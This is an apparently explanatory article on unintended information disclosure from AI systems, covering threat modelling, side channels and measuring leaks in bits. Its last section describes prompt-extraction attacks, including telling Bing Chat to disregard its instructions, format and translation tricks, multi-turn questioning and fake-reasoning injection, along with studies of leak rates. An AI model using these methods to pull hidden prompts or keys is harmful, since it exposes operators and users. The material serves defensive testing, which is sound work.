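# Finding unintended information disclosure in AI system outputs by thinking like an attacker

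## What counts as unintended disclosure from an AI system?

Unintended information disclosure is a security failure in which someone outside an AI system learns something from its output that the operator did not mean them to learn. The operator is whoever runs the application, such as a shop with a support assistant or a hospital with a note-taking tool. The leak may be in the answer itself, an error message, a usage count or the time a reply took. One way to find such leaks is to ask what an adversary could learn from each output. An adversary is a person or program trying to learn protected information, and testers describe one by what it can send, what it can observe and what it already knows.

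### One request, start to finish

Suppose a customer asks in an online shop's support chat whether they can still return a kettle that arrived cracked, order 48213. The shop's assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained to predict what text comes next. The shop rents the model from an AI company, and its software reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests and receive structured responses.

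Before the software passes the question on, it adds other text around it. The system prompt comes first and contains the operator's instructions, which users normally do not see. These might set the tone and explain when to offer a refund, and they can also include business logic. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training page for developers, describes a support chatbot whose system prompt contains a rule for sending customers with a certain tier code to a premium agent and everyone else to a standard one. We will assume the kettle shop has a similar rule.

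The software also adds a schema for each tool the model may use, giving the tool's name, purpose and parameters. It then performs retrieval, searching a document store and adding the passages it finds to the model's context before the model answers. Here the search finds the public returns page and, in the same store, a staff note on when to waive return postage.

The prompt, the user's question, documents and tool results all reach a language model as tokens, which are units of text, often a word or part of one. The model has no separate place for text that it must not repeat. Developers do label the different parts, and AI companies train models to give the operator's instructions more weight. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide for security testers, therefore goes a little too far in describing the input as a single stream with nothing marking which parts the model should take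 instructions from. But the labels are tokens too, and training makes some outputs less likely without making them impossible.

The context doesn't yet include the kettle's delivery date, so the model writes a tool call, a structured request for other software to act or fetch data. The shop's software looks up order 48213 and adds the customer's name, address, delivery date and tier code to the context, perhaps with a staff note about a previous complaint. The hidden context is everything the model receives that the user does not see, including the lookup result, the retrieved passages, the tool descriptions, the system prompt and any policies and settings.

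The model writes its reply one token at a time, at each step computing a probability for every token that could come next. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities, called log probabilities, alongside the text. The customer reads that the kettle came on Tuesday and that there are 30 days to return it. The response also carries metadata, or data that accompanies an answer, such as an identifier, token counts, a timestamp, and possibly the file names of the retrieved passages. It travels to the customer's browser in packets, and anyone on the network path can record their sizes and the time between them. The text, log probabilities, metadata, and packet sizes and timing are all output channels, meaning things the system produces that someone outside it can observe.

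### Information, observer and intention

To call something an unintended disclosure, a tester has to name the information, the observer who learned it, and what the operator intended that observer to know. People tend to look only at the information, and four cases show why that is a mistake.

If an operator publishes its system prompt on its website and a user persuades the assistant to recite it, the recitation is not an unintended disclosure, because the operator meant the prompt to be public. But if the assistant also recites a paragraph that isn't on the website, such as a tool description or a newer rule, that paragraph is a leak.

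Most operators do not publish their system prompts, but users can try to recover them, word for word or in substance, by interacting with the system. This is called prompt extraction. Researchers often do this to ChatGPT, according to *HackedGPT*, the security company Tenable's account of flaws in that product. Tenable's researchers learned from ChatGPT's prompt that it keeps information between conversations through a tool named "bio". If the operator meant to keep such a prompt from users, its extraction is an unintended disclosure, even if it is minor and harms nobody.

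Many operators have never decided whether their system prompt is confidential. They don't show it to users, but they wouldn't mind if it got out. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret". If an operator has followed this advice and put nothing in the prompt that it minds users reading, then a user reading the prompt is not an unintended disclosure. A tester can only find out whether this is the case by asking the operator.

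The assistant shows a customer their own name, address and purchase from the order record. An automated scan for sensitive text would flag this personal data, but the operator intended the customer to see it. Repeating the staff remark in the same record would have been an unintended disclosure, because the shop wrote that remark for its own employees.

The same record becomes the clearest leak of the four when the system shows it to somebody else. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* includes a user receiving another user's personal data among its example scenarios, and this can happen without an adversary. The text can be identical to what the rightful customer saw, so a filter that looks only at the text cannot tell the two situations apart. It must either withhold the address from the rightful customer or reveal it to the stranger too.

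A disclosure can also be unintended even when the system's settings allow it. According to HackerDNA's guide, most real leaks are mundane, such as when someone connects retrieval to a shared drive with loose permissions. The search works as built, but the operator never meant a customer to read the salary file stored there.

A fair objection to this definition is that it depends too heavily on the operator's intent. An operator might deliberately give customers' data to advertisers, which could be unlawful but would not be unintended. The definition leaves such cases to privacy law. OWASP's 2026 wording, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, instead covers confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data that leaves through an unauthorized channel. That wording catches more of the deliberate cases but is less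 useful for testing, because a customer and a stranger may read the same record through the same chat window, and whether that is a disclosure depends on who is reading.

### Stated and inferred disclosure

In a stated disclosure, the secret itself appears in an output, such as when the assistant prints an API key or recites its prompt. Testers can look for this by planting a unique value, called a canary, in the hidden context. If the canary appears or is used elsewhere, information has leaked.

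In an inferred disclosure, the secret never appears in the outputs, but an observer can work it out from differences between them. OWASP's 2025 guidance gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose system prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. Suppose a user asks whether $6,000 would go through and gets a no, then tries $3,000 and gets a yes. If the limit is a multiple of $100 and no higher than $10,000, there are 100 possible values. Each answer can cut the remaining values roughly in half, so seven consistent answers are always enough to find the limit (2^7 = 128). Language models do not answer consistently, so a real attempt would need some repetition. A canary in the prompt would not detect this disclosure, because the chatbot never repeats the prompt's text.

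OWASP acknowledged this in 2025, writing that attackers "will almost certainly be able to determine many of the guardrails" just by using the application and watching the results. It gives no measurements to support "almost certainly", but arithmetic supports the claim for simple rules.

Let S be the secret and O be everything a given observer can record. The observer learns nothing about S if O has the same probability distribution whatever value S takes. If the distribution changes with S, O carries some information about S, though perhaps too little to be useful. Testers approximate this condition with a paired test, in which they run the same request with two different secrets and check whether anything observable differs.

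"Anything observable" includes much more than the wording of answers. Many applications serve several client organisations, or tenants, from one search index. According to HackerDNA's guide, the search often runs across the whole index before the application removes documents the user isn't allowed to see. Although the user never receives those documents, they can still affect the number of results, the spread of relevance scores and the response time. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, also warns that attackers may infer things about other customers' documents even with authentication in place.

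The observer doesn't have to be a user either. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstract of "Whisper Leak", an attack in which an eavesdropper infers the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of encrypted packets, without sending the assistant anything or reading its words. Size and timing are side channels, which are physical or operational traces that depend on protected information.

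### From "System Prompt Leakage" to "Hidden Context Exposure"

OWASP keeps a ranked list of the ten most serious security risks in applications built on language models, and many testers organise their findings by it. The 2025 edition had an entry called System Prompt Leakage, which covered four kinds of content: credentials and details of the system's architecture, internal rules such as a bank's transaction limit, the criteria for refusing requests, and user roles and permissions.

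Even then, OWASP argued that the leak is seldom the real problem. The mistake is storing a password in the prompt, or relying on a language model to check permissions when nothing else stops a user from acting as an administrator. OWASP's bank example is weak on this point because its attackers get past the transaction limit by knowing what it is. That would work only if the bank enforced the limit solely by asking the model to.

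The title was too narrow for the argument, because the system prompt is only one place where such content sits. OWASP (2026) renamed the entry Hidden Context Exposure in the *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, released in August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary that quotes the document at length, lists what the category now covers: the system prompt, developer instructions, tool and function schemas, policy text that the application retrieves from document stores or configuration, and any other material in the context that the end user cannot see.

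Of the additions, tool schemas have the clearest practical effect. In one of SecureFlag's scenarios, an attacker who extracts them gets no credential and breaks no rule, but learns which tools exist and what parameters they accept, and can use this to plan the next attempt. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, writes that attackers increasingly map tool schemas and the limits of guardrails before they attack. Meiri writes for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications, and this is a reason for some caution about "increasingly".

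The entry fell from seventh place to eighth in the new edition, but this is weak evidence about how often such leaks occur. When it announced the list, OWASP (2026) said it had tested experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents, but according to Invicti, the experts' vote still carried three-quarters of the weight. The other quarter came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. If an AI system recites its prompt and the prompt contains no password, the incident may never be recorded in such a database.

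Wide as it is, Hidden Context Exposure does not cover everything that the definition above counts as a leak. HackerDNA's summary of the 2026 list puts tool-call arguments, logs, timing and token-length patterns under Sensitive Information Disclosure, and leaks between tenants under Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (an embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text's meaning, which search systems compare). On that reading, the examples so far fall out like this:

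| What gets out | Who learns it | Kind | OWASP 2026 category |
|---|---|---|---|
| An API key in the system prompt | A user who extracts the prompt | Stated | Hidden Context Exposure and Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| A transaction limit in the system prompt | A user who asks about several amounts | Inferred | Hidden Context Exposure |
| A customer's order record | A different customer | Stated | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
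| The existence of another tenant's document | A user of the same search index | Inferred | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| The topic of an encrypted conversation | Someone recording network traffic | Inferred | Sensitive Information Disclosure |

A tester who worked through the hidden-context entry alone would miss the last three rows.

OWASP's 2026 document, as quoted by Invicti, says practitioners should "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". According to SC Media's article, this means developers should keep credentials, tokens and other secrets out of the context, and should not rely on its secrecy alone to enforce a permission or policy. The severity of an exposure depends on what the hidden context contained, so OWASP's scale runs from informational to critical.

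The rule is easy to follow for a password, because the model never needs to read one. The software that carries out the tool call can hold it instead. The kettle order is harder because the assistant cannot give the delivery date without reading the record, so some personal data has to enter the context. To follow the rule, the lookup has to check whose order it is and return only what that customer may see, since anything it returns may end up in the reply. The kettle shop's lookup returned the delivery date needed to answer the question, along with an unneeded tier code and staff remark.

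## How do you examine a system one output at a time?

The kettle shop's developers could have caught the surplus staff remark by looking at what the lookup returned and asking what a customer might learn from it. A tester does this for every output channel, following the same steps each time:

1. List what needs protecting.
2. List the observers and what each of them already knows.
3. List every output channel.
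4. For each channel, work out what it varies with.
5. Ask what an adversary could infer from that variation, and what they could do next.
6. Run a paired test to see whether the channel does vary with the secret.
7. Record the finding.

The tester considers the secrets before the channels because many channels look harmless until someone has a particular secret in mind. For example, a tester who hasn't noticed that some customer records contain long staff notes would see no risk in a token count.

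### What needs protecting, and from whom

A hypothetical health insurer offers its members a chat assistant. Members log in to ask what their policy covers and to check the status of a claim. The assistant searches a document store and can look up a claim by its number. Its system prompt contains a rule that sends any claim above $2,000 to a human reviewer.

The obvious secrets are the claim records, with their diagnoses and bills. But some facts about the records need protecting too, such as whether a claim exists. If the claim comes from a clinic that only treats addiction, its existence reveals the diagnosis. The insurer would also want to keep secret the $2,000 rule, which claims its fraud investigators have opened, and perhaps how many claims it handles in a year.

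Members are the most obvious observers. Others include the employer that buys the cover for its staff and gets a monthly usage report, and anyone on the same Wi-Fi network as a member. The assistant's writing can also reach people who have never used it. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks in deployed language models, gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that drafts an email to a user's manager and mentions that the user is talking to other companies about a job.

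The more an observer already knows, the less additional information they need. A colleague who knows that Ana was off sick for most of March can infer much more from a date and an amount than a stranger can.

### Listing the channels

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, write the output of a service built on a language model as

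y = f(LLM(x | θ))

Here x is the user's request and y is what the user can observe. Li and colleagues use θ for the system prompt, but the formula is more useful to a tester if θ stands for the whole hidden context. LLM(x | θ) is then the model's output given the request and the hidden context, and f is the processing that determines how much of that output the user sees.

In a simple chatbot, f changes nothing, so the user reads exactly what the model wrote. In an agent, where the model acts through other software, f can discard most of the model's output. The user of an agent that operates a phone may see only taps and swipes, and a retrieval system may remove its search logs before showing the answer.

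The tester examines what f lets through. A stricter f helps. Li and colleagues had a model write its reasoning, tool calls and final answer as separate parts, then used a script to delete everything except the answer. An existing prompt extraction attack recovered less of the system prompt from the answer alone than from the full output. But they also built a new attack for agents that show only their final outputs. The prompts it recovered matched the real ones more closely than those from earlier attacks, by an average of 12.2%, so a good deal of θ can still get past f.

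The formula needs two adjustments before a tester can use it. Each observer needs a separate f, because the member sees the reply, the employer sees a monthly total, and the person on the Wi-Fi network sees encrypted packets. The formula also doesn't include how long the computation took, so the tester has to add time to the list.

For the rest of the list, there is a ready-made inventory in Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a design that would let customers check whether an AI company ran the model they paid for. The company would attach a mathematical proof to each response, and the proof must not give away anything hidden. To say what "anything hidden" means, Song first had to write down what customers can see already. According to Song, APIs in the style of OpenAI's and Anthropic's return:

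- the visible content of the reply
- the finish reason, which says why the model stopped
- usage counts, including the number of tokens the model spent on hidden reasoning
- cache-hit counts, which say how much of the input the company had already processed and kept
- the service tier, or class of service
- a backend fingerprint, which identifies the setup that served the request
- the timing of the reply as it streams in
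- error messages.

Only the first item is the answer. The reasoning-token count, as Song points out, reveals how long the hidden reasoning was.

Song wrote this list to define a proof system, and it has gaps when used to find leaks. It leaves out log probabilities and covers nothing beyond the AI company's API. The insurer's own software also outputs the file names of retrieved documents, a status line showing what the assistant is doing, and the employer's report. Du and colleagues add links to shared conversations, which have turned up in search engines, and the memory that some chatbots keep between sessions.

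Song's design deliberately has no running counter that customers can see, because a customer could watch the number rise and learn how many requests other customers were making. The insurer may have such a counter without realizing it. If it numbers its claims in order, a member who files one claim on Monday and another on Friday can subtract the first number from the second to work out how many claims were filed in between.

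### Filling in the table

With the secrets, observers and channels listed, the tester fills in a row for each channel. The insurer's table might look like this, with every entry invented:

| Channel | Observer | What it varies with | What an adversary could infer | What they could do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer text | Member | System prompt, retrieved passages, claim record | Claims above $2,000 go to a human reviewer | Split a large claim into smaller ones |
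| Error message from the claim lookup | Any member | Whether the claim exists and who owns it | A given number belongs to someone else's claim | Collect valid numbers and quote them to sound genuine on the phone |
| File names of sources | Member | Which documents the search found | The insurer is investigating a certain clinic | Warn the clinic |
| Status line ("Checking with investigations...") | Member | Which tools the model called | An investigator has opened this claim | Withdraw the claim or tidy up the paperwork |
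| Token count | Member who opens the browser's developer tools | Length of the hidden context | This claim has long staff notes | Aim questions at the notes |
| Response time | Any member | Whether the lookup found a record | A claim exists, even if the error message doesn't say so | Go on collecting valid numbers |
| Packet sizes and timing | Someone on the same network | Length and pace of the reply | What the member is asking about | Approach or embarrass the member |
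| Monthly usage report | Employer | Topics that employees raised | Someone in a team of three is asking about fertility treatment | Pass that person over for promotion |

The error message row deserves the most attention because the message leaks information even though the developer did the access control correctly. If a member types a claim number that the insurer has never used, the assistant replies "No such claim". If the number belongs to another member, it replies "You are not authorised to view this claim". No record reaches the wrong person, but the difference between the two messages lets any member find out whether a given claim exists.

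How much this reveals depends on how the insurer numbers its claims. Suppose it numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and has fewer than a million. A member can find the highest number in use in at most 20 tries (2^20 is a little over a million) by halving the range each time, as a user could with the bank's transaction limit. That number is the total number of claims, which the insurer wanted to keep from its competitors. If each claim number also starts with a code for the kind of treatment, the member can find the total for each kind in the same way. A colleague who has glimpsed most of a claim number on an envelope can use the messages to narrow down the missing digits.

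Some rows won't reveal anything useful to an attacker. For example, the file names may all refer to versions of the member handbook. If the tester can't think of a next step for an inference, they should keep the row and leave that cell blank, because another channel may supply what is missing.

Such combinations are easy to overlook when you go row by row. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of methods, describes the same weakness in an analysis of a test system for power grids, where working through the components one at a time was quick and effective but could miss threats that arise only from interactions between them. In the insurer's case, the monthly report shows the employer that someone in a team of three asked about fertility treatment, but not who. The employer also runs the office Wi-Fi. If its logs show that only one of the three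 connected to the insurer's site that month, the employer can work out who asked. Eight channels make 28 pairs, few enough to check them all.

### The paired test

The third column of the table is guesswork until someone runs a test. In a paired test, the tester sends the same request x to two copies of the system whose hidden contexts, θ and θ′, differ only in the secret. The tester then compares f(LLM(x | θ)) with f(LLM(x | θ′)), and the time each took.

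For the status line, the tester could create two fictitious claims that are identical except that an investigator has opened one of them. They ask the assistant for the status of each claim and save the full responses, including fields the web page doesn't display. For the error message, the secret is whether a claim exists. The tester asks about an unused claim number, has a colleague file a test claim under that number from a different account, and asks again.

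The request has to stay the same because a different question may change the response whatever the secret is. Everything else that could affect the output also has to stay the same, such as the model version, the account and the earlier conversation. Caching is easy to miss. Du and colleagues explain that services often store their work on a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins the same way, which makes the later reply start sooner. A tester who always runs the secret-free copy first could mistake the second reply's earlier start for a leak.

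Using more than one pair helps the tester identify what a channel reveals. If a claim with a 40-word staff note produces a different token count from a claim with no note, the channel reveals something about length. The tester can then compare two different notes with the same number of tokens. If those counts match, the channel probably reveals the note's length but not its content, which is a smaller leak.

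Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, so one difference between runs with different secrets is often enough to show a leak. Language models often vary their output even when the input is the same, so the tester also needs to run the same secret twice. If those two outputs differ as much as the outputs for different secrets did, the original difference is no evidence of a leak, and the tester will need repeated trials to say more. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* makes the general point that threat modelling developed around software with predictable inputs and known code paths, and that generative systems break many of those assumptions.

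Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, since the test covers just one request and two values of the secret. In an extreme example from Song, an honest AI company's proof fails on about one response in a million, and whether it fails depends on the model's hidden calculations. A tester who ran 20 pairs would almost certainly see no failures, but an adversary who sent a million requests could use the failures to tell hidden states apart noticeably better than by guessing. Song adds that announcing the failures in a public outage log wouldn't prevent the leak, because the log would then reveal the same information. A tester should therefore include the operator's status page in the list of channels.

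Cryptographers have a stricter standard, which is to prove that a program given only the permitted information could have produced everything else the customer sees. The customer then learns nothing new from the rest, whatever the secret is. Song proves that the design meets this standard under a list of assumptions. Nobody could realistically prove the same for the insurer's chat window, so the insurer has to rely on paired tests.

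The record of a finding should let someone else repeat it. It needs the channel, the observer, the secret, the exact request, both outputs, the date, the model version, the inference and the next step. Testers should also record tests that found nothing, so that the next tester knows which channels have been checked. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* warns that listing threats without analysing countermeasures "produces a list nobody can act on", so each finding also needs a proposed fix or a note that the operator has accepted the risk. Such a note also records what the operator intended, and whether a later disclosure counts as unintended depends on that intent.

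### Measuring a leak in bits

Testers can measure a channel's leakage in bits. If a secret has N equally likely values, and an observation leaves n of them possible and still equally likely, the observation has leaked log₂(N/n) bits. For example, an answer that halves the possibilities leaks one bit.

Say the insurer has 1,024 customers and an adversary wants to know which of them made a certain claim. Since 1,024 is 2^10, finding the customer takes 10 bits. If each yes/no answer halves the set, 512 customers remain after the first answer, 256 after the second, and one after the tenth. Asking about customers one at a time ("Is it Ana?") can take 1,023 questions, and takes about 512 on average. The first such question yields only about 0.011 bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be no.

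So the tester needs to check whether a channel reveals information about groups or only about individuals. The insurer's error message covers one claim number at a time. It would be far more dangerous if the assistant also accepted searches such as "claims by members in Leeds born before 1980" and worded its refusals differently depending on whether any existed. Ten well-chosen searches could then identify the customer without the assistant showing a record.

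An adversary with prior knowledge needs fewer additional bits. If they know that the claimant works in a department of 32 people, they need five halvings instead of ten.

When the values are not equally likely, the general measure is the mutual information between the secret S and the observation O:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O), where H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

H(S) is the observer's uncertainty about the secret before looking, and H(S | O) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is zero exactly when the observation gives no information about the secret. A yes/no answer can leak at most one bit, and leaks less if the model is sometimes wrong.

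Bits measure the amount of information disclosed, not the harm it can cause. A single bit that reveals whether Ana has a claim from an addiction clinic is much worse than ten bits of a random session identifier.

### "Think like an attacker"

People in security have long called the habit behind these steps the security mindset. In *The Security Mindset* (Schneier on Security, 2008), Bruce Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding no ants, only a card to fill in with an address so that the company could post some. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address you wrote on the card. The essay also describes a student in a computer security course who noticed that a car dealership had returned her car after a service when she gave only her last name.

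Schneier argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Some readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly plan for failures with no intelligence behind them, such as floods and lightning, while security people plan for someone who is trying to cause a failure. For example, a developer who plans for typing mistakes will want the insurer's error messages to be as specific as possible.

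Microsoft had by then been trying for years to turn this way of thinking into a procedure. Kohnfelder and Garg's *The threats to our products* (1999) presented STRIDE, a scheme named after the initials of its six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that you did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Microsoft's *The STRIDE Threat Model* defines information disclosure as the exposure of information to people who are not supposed to have it. *Information Disclosure (STRIDE)*, a guidance page from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, includes inference among the ways this can happen. It advises considering what information you are revealing and whether a malicious user could use it, which is close to steps 4 and 5.

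Someone using STRIDE draws a diagram of the system and checks each part against a chart showing which threats apply to that kind of part. Information disclosure applies to processes, data stores and the flows of data between them, but not to the people and outside systems at the edges of the diagram.

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, thought "think like an attacker" was bad advice for most people. In *Think Like An Attacker?* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008), Shostack complained that "most people have no clue how to do it". Few could say what an attacker cares about or how one would tackle a problem. Shostack had started asking people to think like a professional chef instead, and most had no idea how to plan a menu or cook a hundred dinners in an hour. *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (2016), on the same blog, repeats the objection but grants that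 defenders still need to pay attention to what real attackers do.

Microsoft's experience supports this. During a security drive in 2002, the company trained about 8,500 Windows developers and told them to draw a diagram and then "think up threats" under the STRIDE headings. Lipner, who was there, writes in *Software development teams* (2017) that this worked tolerably when a team included someone with real security skills, but otherwise "it just led to frustration". The trainers also sent test teams to find weaknesses on their own, but they found too few interesting bugs to come close to justifying the effort. Lipner concluded that motivated engineers can do the job well if someone tells them concretely what to look for. By 2007 Microsoft was teaching people to use a chart, instead of brainstorming, to get from a diagram to a set of threats.

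A fixed list of questions answers Shostack's objection in the same way. A developer may have no idea how an attacker spends the day, but can find out what a token count varies with. John Kelsey, a former security consultant who commented on Shostack's 2008 post, defended the advice to think like an attacker, saying that it stops designers from looking for reasons why attacks are impossible. But his best evidence supports asking questions. He had often found major problems just by asking a system's designer "why can't I do X" two or three times. The designer often had all the information needed to find the attack, but had missed it because they weren't looking.

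### What people miss even with a list

People working from a list can still miss things on it. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, asked 41 master's students, in ten teams, to apply STRIDE to a newspaper publishing system. Two experts decided which threats in STRIDE's catalogue applied, then checked the teams' reports against them. The average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and overlooked 38.7. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the team found only 36% of those that applied. Another 16 students, who analysed a version of the system with more security built in, found 31%.

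Information disclosure was one of the two categories with the most overlooked threats. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting. They suspected that the number of threats had overwhelmed people, since the catalogue has 16 entries for information disclosure alone. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more.

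These were students working on a single system, and professionals might do better. A missed catalogue entry is also not necessarily a serious vulnerability. Still, the result suggests that a list is not enough, because these teams had one, along with more training than most practitioners at Microsoft got. Part of the problem may be a shortcut that STRIDE allows, in which an analyst examines one data flow and treats it as representative of all similar ones. This would be a mistake with output channels, since two fields in the same response can depend on different secrets. A table with a row for every channel makes skipped channels obvious, though the study did not test whether this helps.

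Newer methods designed for generative AI also have gaps. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three of them to one company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. None identified system prompt leakage, although the researchers counted only clear matches with OWASP's categories. Seven of the company's developers reviewed the results and suggested, among other things, checklists and templates to make the methods usable.

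When Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied one of the methods, they did not count the system's status messages as possible disclosures, reasoning that such messages do not, in principle, carry rich or sensitive information. But the insurer's "not authorised" is also a status message. The company's system checks incoming emails for duplicates, and if it told a sender that their email was a duplicate, the sender would learn that somebody had already sent the same thing.

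## Why do system prompts appear in answers?

A language model has to read its system prompt to follow it. It also has to be able to copy text from its context, because people often ask it to quote a contract or return a corrected email. When the insurer's assistant recites its $2,000 rule to a member, it is using that same ability, not malfunctioning.

An operator who wants to keep the system prompt secret usually says so in the prompt. But that instruction is just text in the same context as the user's messages, which can override it. Models are trained to give more weight to the operator's instructions, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

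The labels that mark who wrote each part of the input also help less than you might expect. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that this depends on how the passage sounds rather than on its label. When the researchers added fake reasoning, written to sound like the model's own, to user messages and tool outputs, 60% of their attacks on leading models succeeded, compared with almost none without it. These attacks were meant to take over a model's behaviour, not to read its prompt, but a user who sounds like the developer might well benefit from the same confusion.

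*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested how well the hierarchy protects a secret. The study used 363 models from the 6 October 2026 catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API. Each model got a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to prompt the model into printing the code, and succeeded with 296 models. Another 17 could not be tested, for instance because they produced only audio, so 86% of the models that could answer revealed the code.

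A model counted as leaking if it revealed the secret in even one conversation, so the figure measures how many models can leak a secret, not how often they do. The 50 models that didn't leak it may still be unsafe, because Serpa and colleagues simply ran out of things to try. The code was also meaningless, and a model might guard something labelled as a credit card number more carefully.

### Four ways to get at a prompt

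The simplest way to get a system prompt is to ask for it, perhaps while claiming to be the developer. The best-known early case is Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, told it to disregard its earlier instructions and then asked what they were. It printed a list of rules that included its internal code name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing that name. Microsoft later confirmed that the rules were genuine.

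Companies have since trained many models to refuse such requests, but a second family of attacks gets around the refusal by asking for the prompt in another format. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) tested these attacks in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*. They wrote 80 system prompts containing sensitive details and kept the 46 that their models refused to disclose when asked directly. They then asked for the same prompts in various formats and used another model to check whether each reply leaked anything, even in part or in paraphrase.

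When the researchers asked for TOML, a configuration file format, the seven models leaked in 53% to 91% of cases. They leaked in 4% to 26% of cases for Base64, which encodes text as a jumble of letters and digits, and in 0% to 20% for Morse code. TOML leaves the words readable, so these results suggest that the attacks don't work by disguising the text. Sahu and colleagues conclude that the models mistake the request for a harmless formatting task. That seems right, although the models may also be worse at Morse. The researchers did check beforehand that each model could produce each format. Most of the seven were small or old even at the time, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3 8B, and newer models have replaced them.

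Translation belongs to the same family. In the study by Serpa and colleagues, 170 of 300 successes (four of them with models released after the catalogue date) involved a language other than English, and 119 of those involved French. The French count doesn't show that French is a special weakness, because the campaign tried translation first and set each model aside once it had leaked, so later techniques were tested only on the remaining models.

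A third family of attacks spreads the extraction over a conversation. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) distinguishes requests that a filter can recognise in a single message from those that divide the goal among several related questions. An attacker might ask what the assistant can help with, then what it declines, and then how it chooses when two rules conflict. None of these questions looks like an attempt to steal a prompt. The assistant's replies also become part of the context, so by the third question, adding a little more detail is a natural continuation of what it has already written.

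In the last family of attacks, the attacker never mentions the prompt. They send ordinary questions, collect the answers, and have another model work out what instructions could have produced them. The assistant gets no suspicious request that it could refuse, but the result tends to be a description of the application rather than the text of its prompt. Li and colleagues tried two such attacks on a chatbot whose prompts they knew, and recovered an average of 0.3% of the prompts' key terms with one and 4.8% with the other. A description might be enough for an attacker who wants to imitate the application, but it wouldn't reveal an API key, because the chatbot's ordinary answers don't depend on the key.

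### What 1,200 applications gave away

Serpa and colleagues wrote the prompt that they attacked, but Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked the system prompts of real applications for their paper *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*. They picked 200 applications from each of six platforms where people build and share them: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. They sampled by popularity, function and category to avoid testing only one kind of application.

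The queries came from collections that security enthusiasts had posted online. Yang and colleagues sent each query to each application ten times, since a model may refuse once and comply the next time. Developers on these platforms don't publish their prompts, so the researchers checked the output with any developer who had left contact details. Otherwise they looked for output with the same meaning in at least seven of the ten repetitions, and two researchers then had to agree independently that it was a leak.

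By this test, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 89%. The rate ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% across platforms, though Yang and colleagues don't say which platform had which rate. An earlier study, cited by Serpa and colleagues, found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable, so the high rate is not unique to this sample.

The confirmation procedure would miss an application that leaked its prompt only one time in three, unless the developer confirmed the leak. It would also count an invented prompt as a leak if the model produced the same plausible text every time. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,064 leaks a developer confirmed, which would be the most useful number to have.

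Here is what the leaked prompts contained:

| Content | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| Task instructions and operating rules | 100% |
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% |
| Material from the application's private documents | 4.7% |
| The developer's personal details, such as a home address | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as API keys and private server addresses | 1.6% |
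| Internal rules for defending the model against attacks | 0.8% |

The 1.6% comes to about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put a key for Amap, a Chinese mapping service, in the prompt. Anyone who extracted the key could have used the service at the developer's expense. The developer cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers, who contacted 368 developers. Many of those who replied were surprised that users could access their prompts. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while the other four platforms acknowledged the reports but assigned no formal severity.

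For most of these applications, then, the leak exposed little more than the prompt the developer had written. That still matters to someone who makes a living from a well-written prompt, because a competitor can paste it into their own application.

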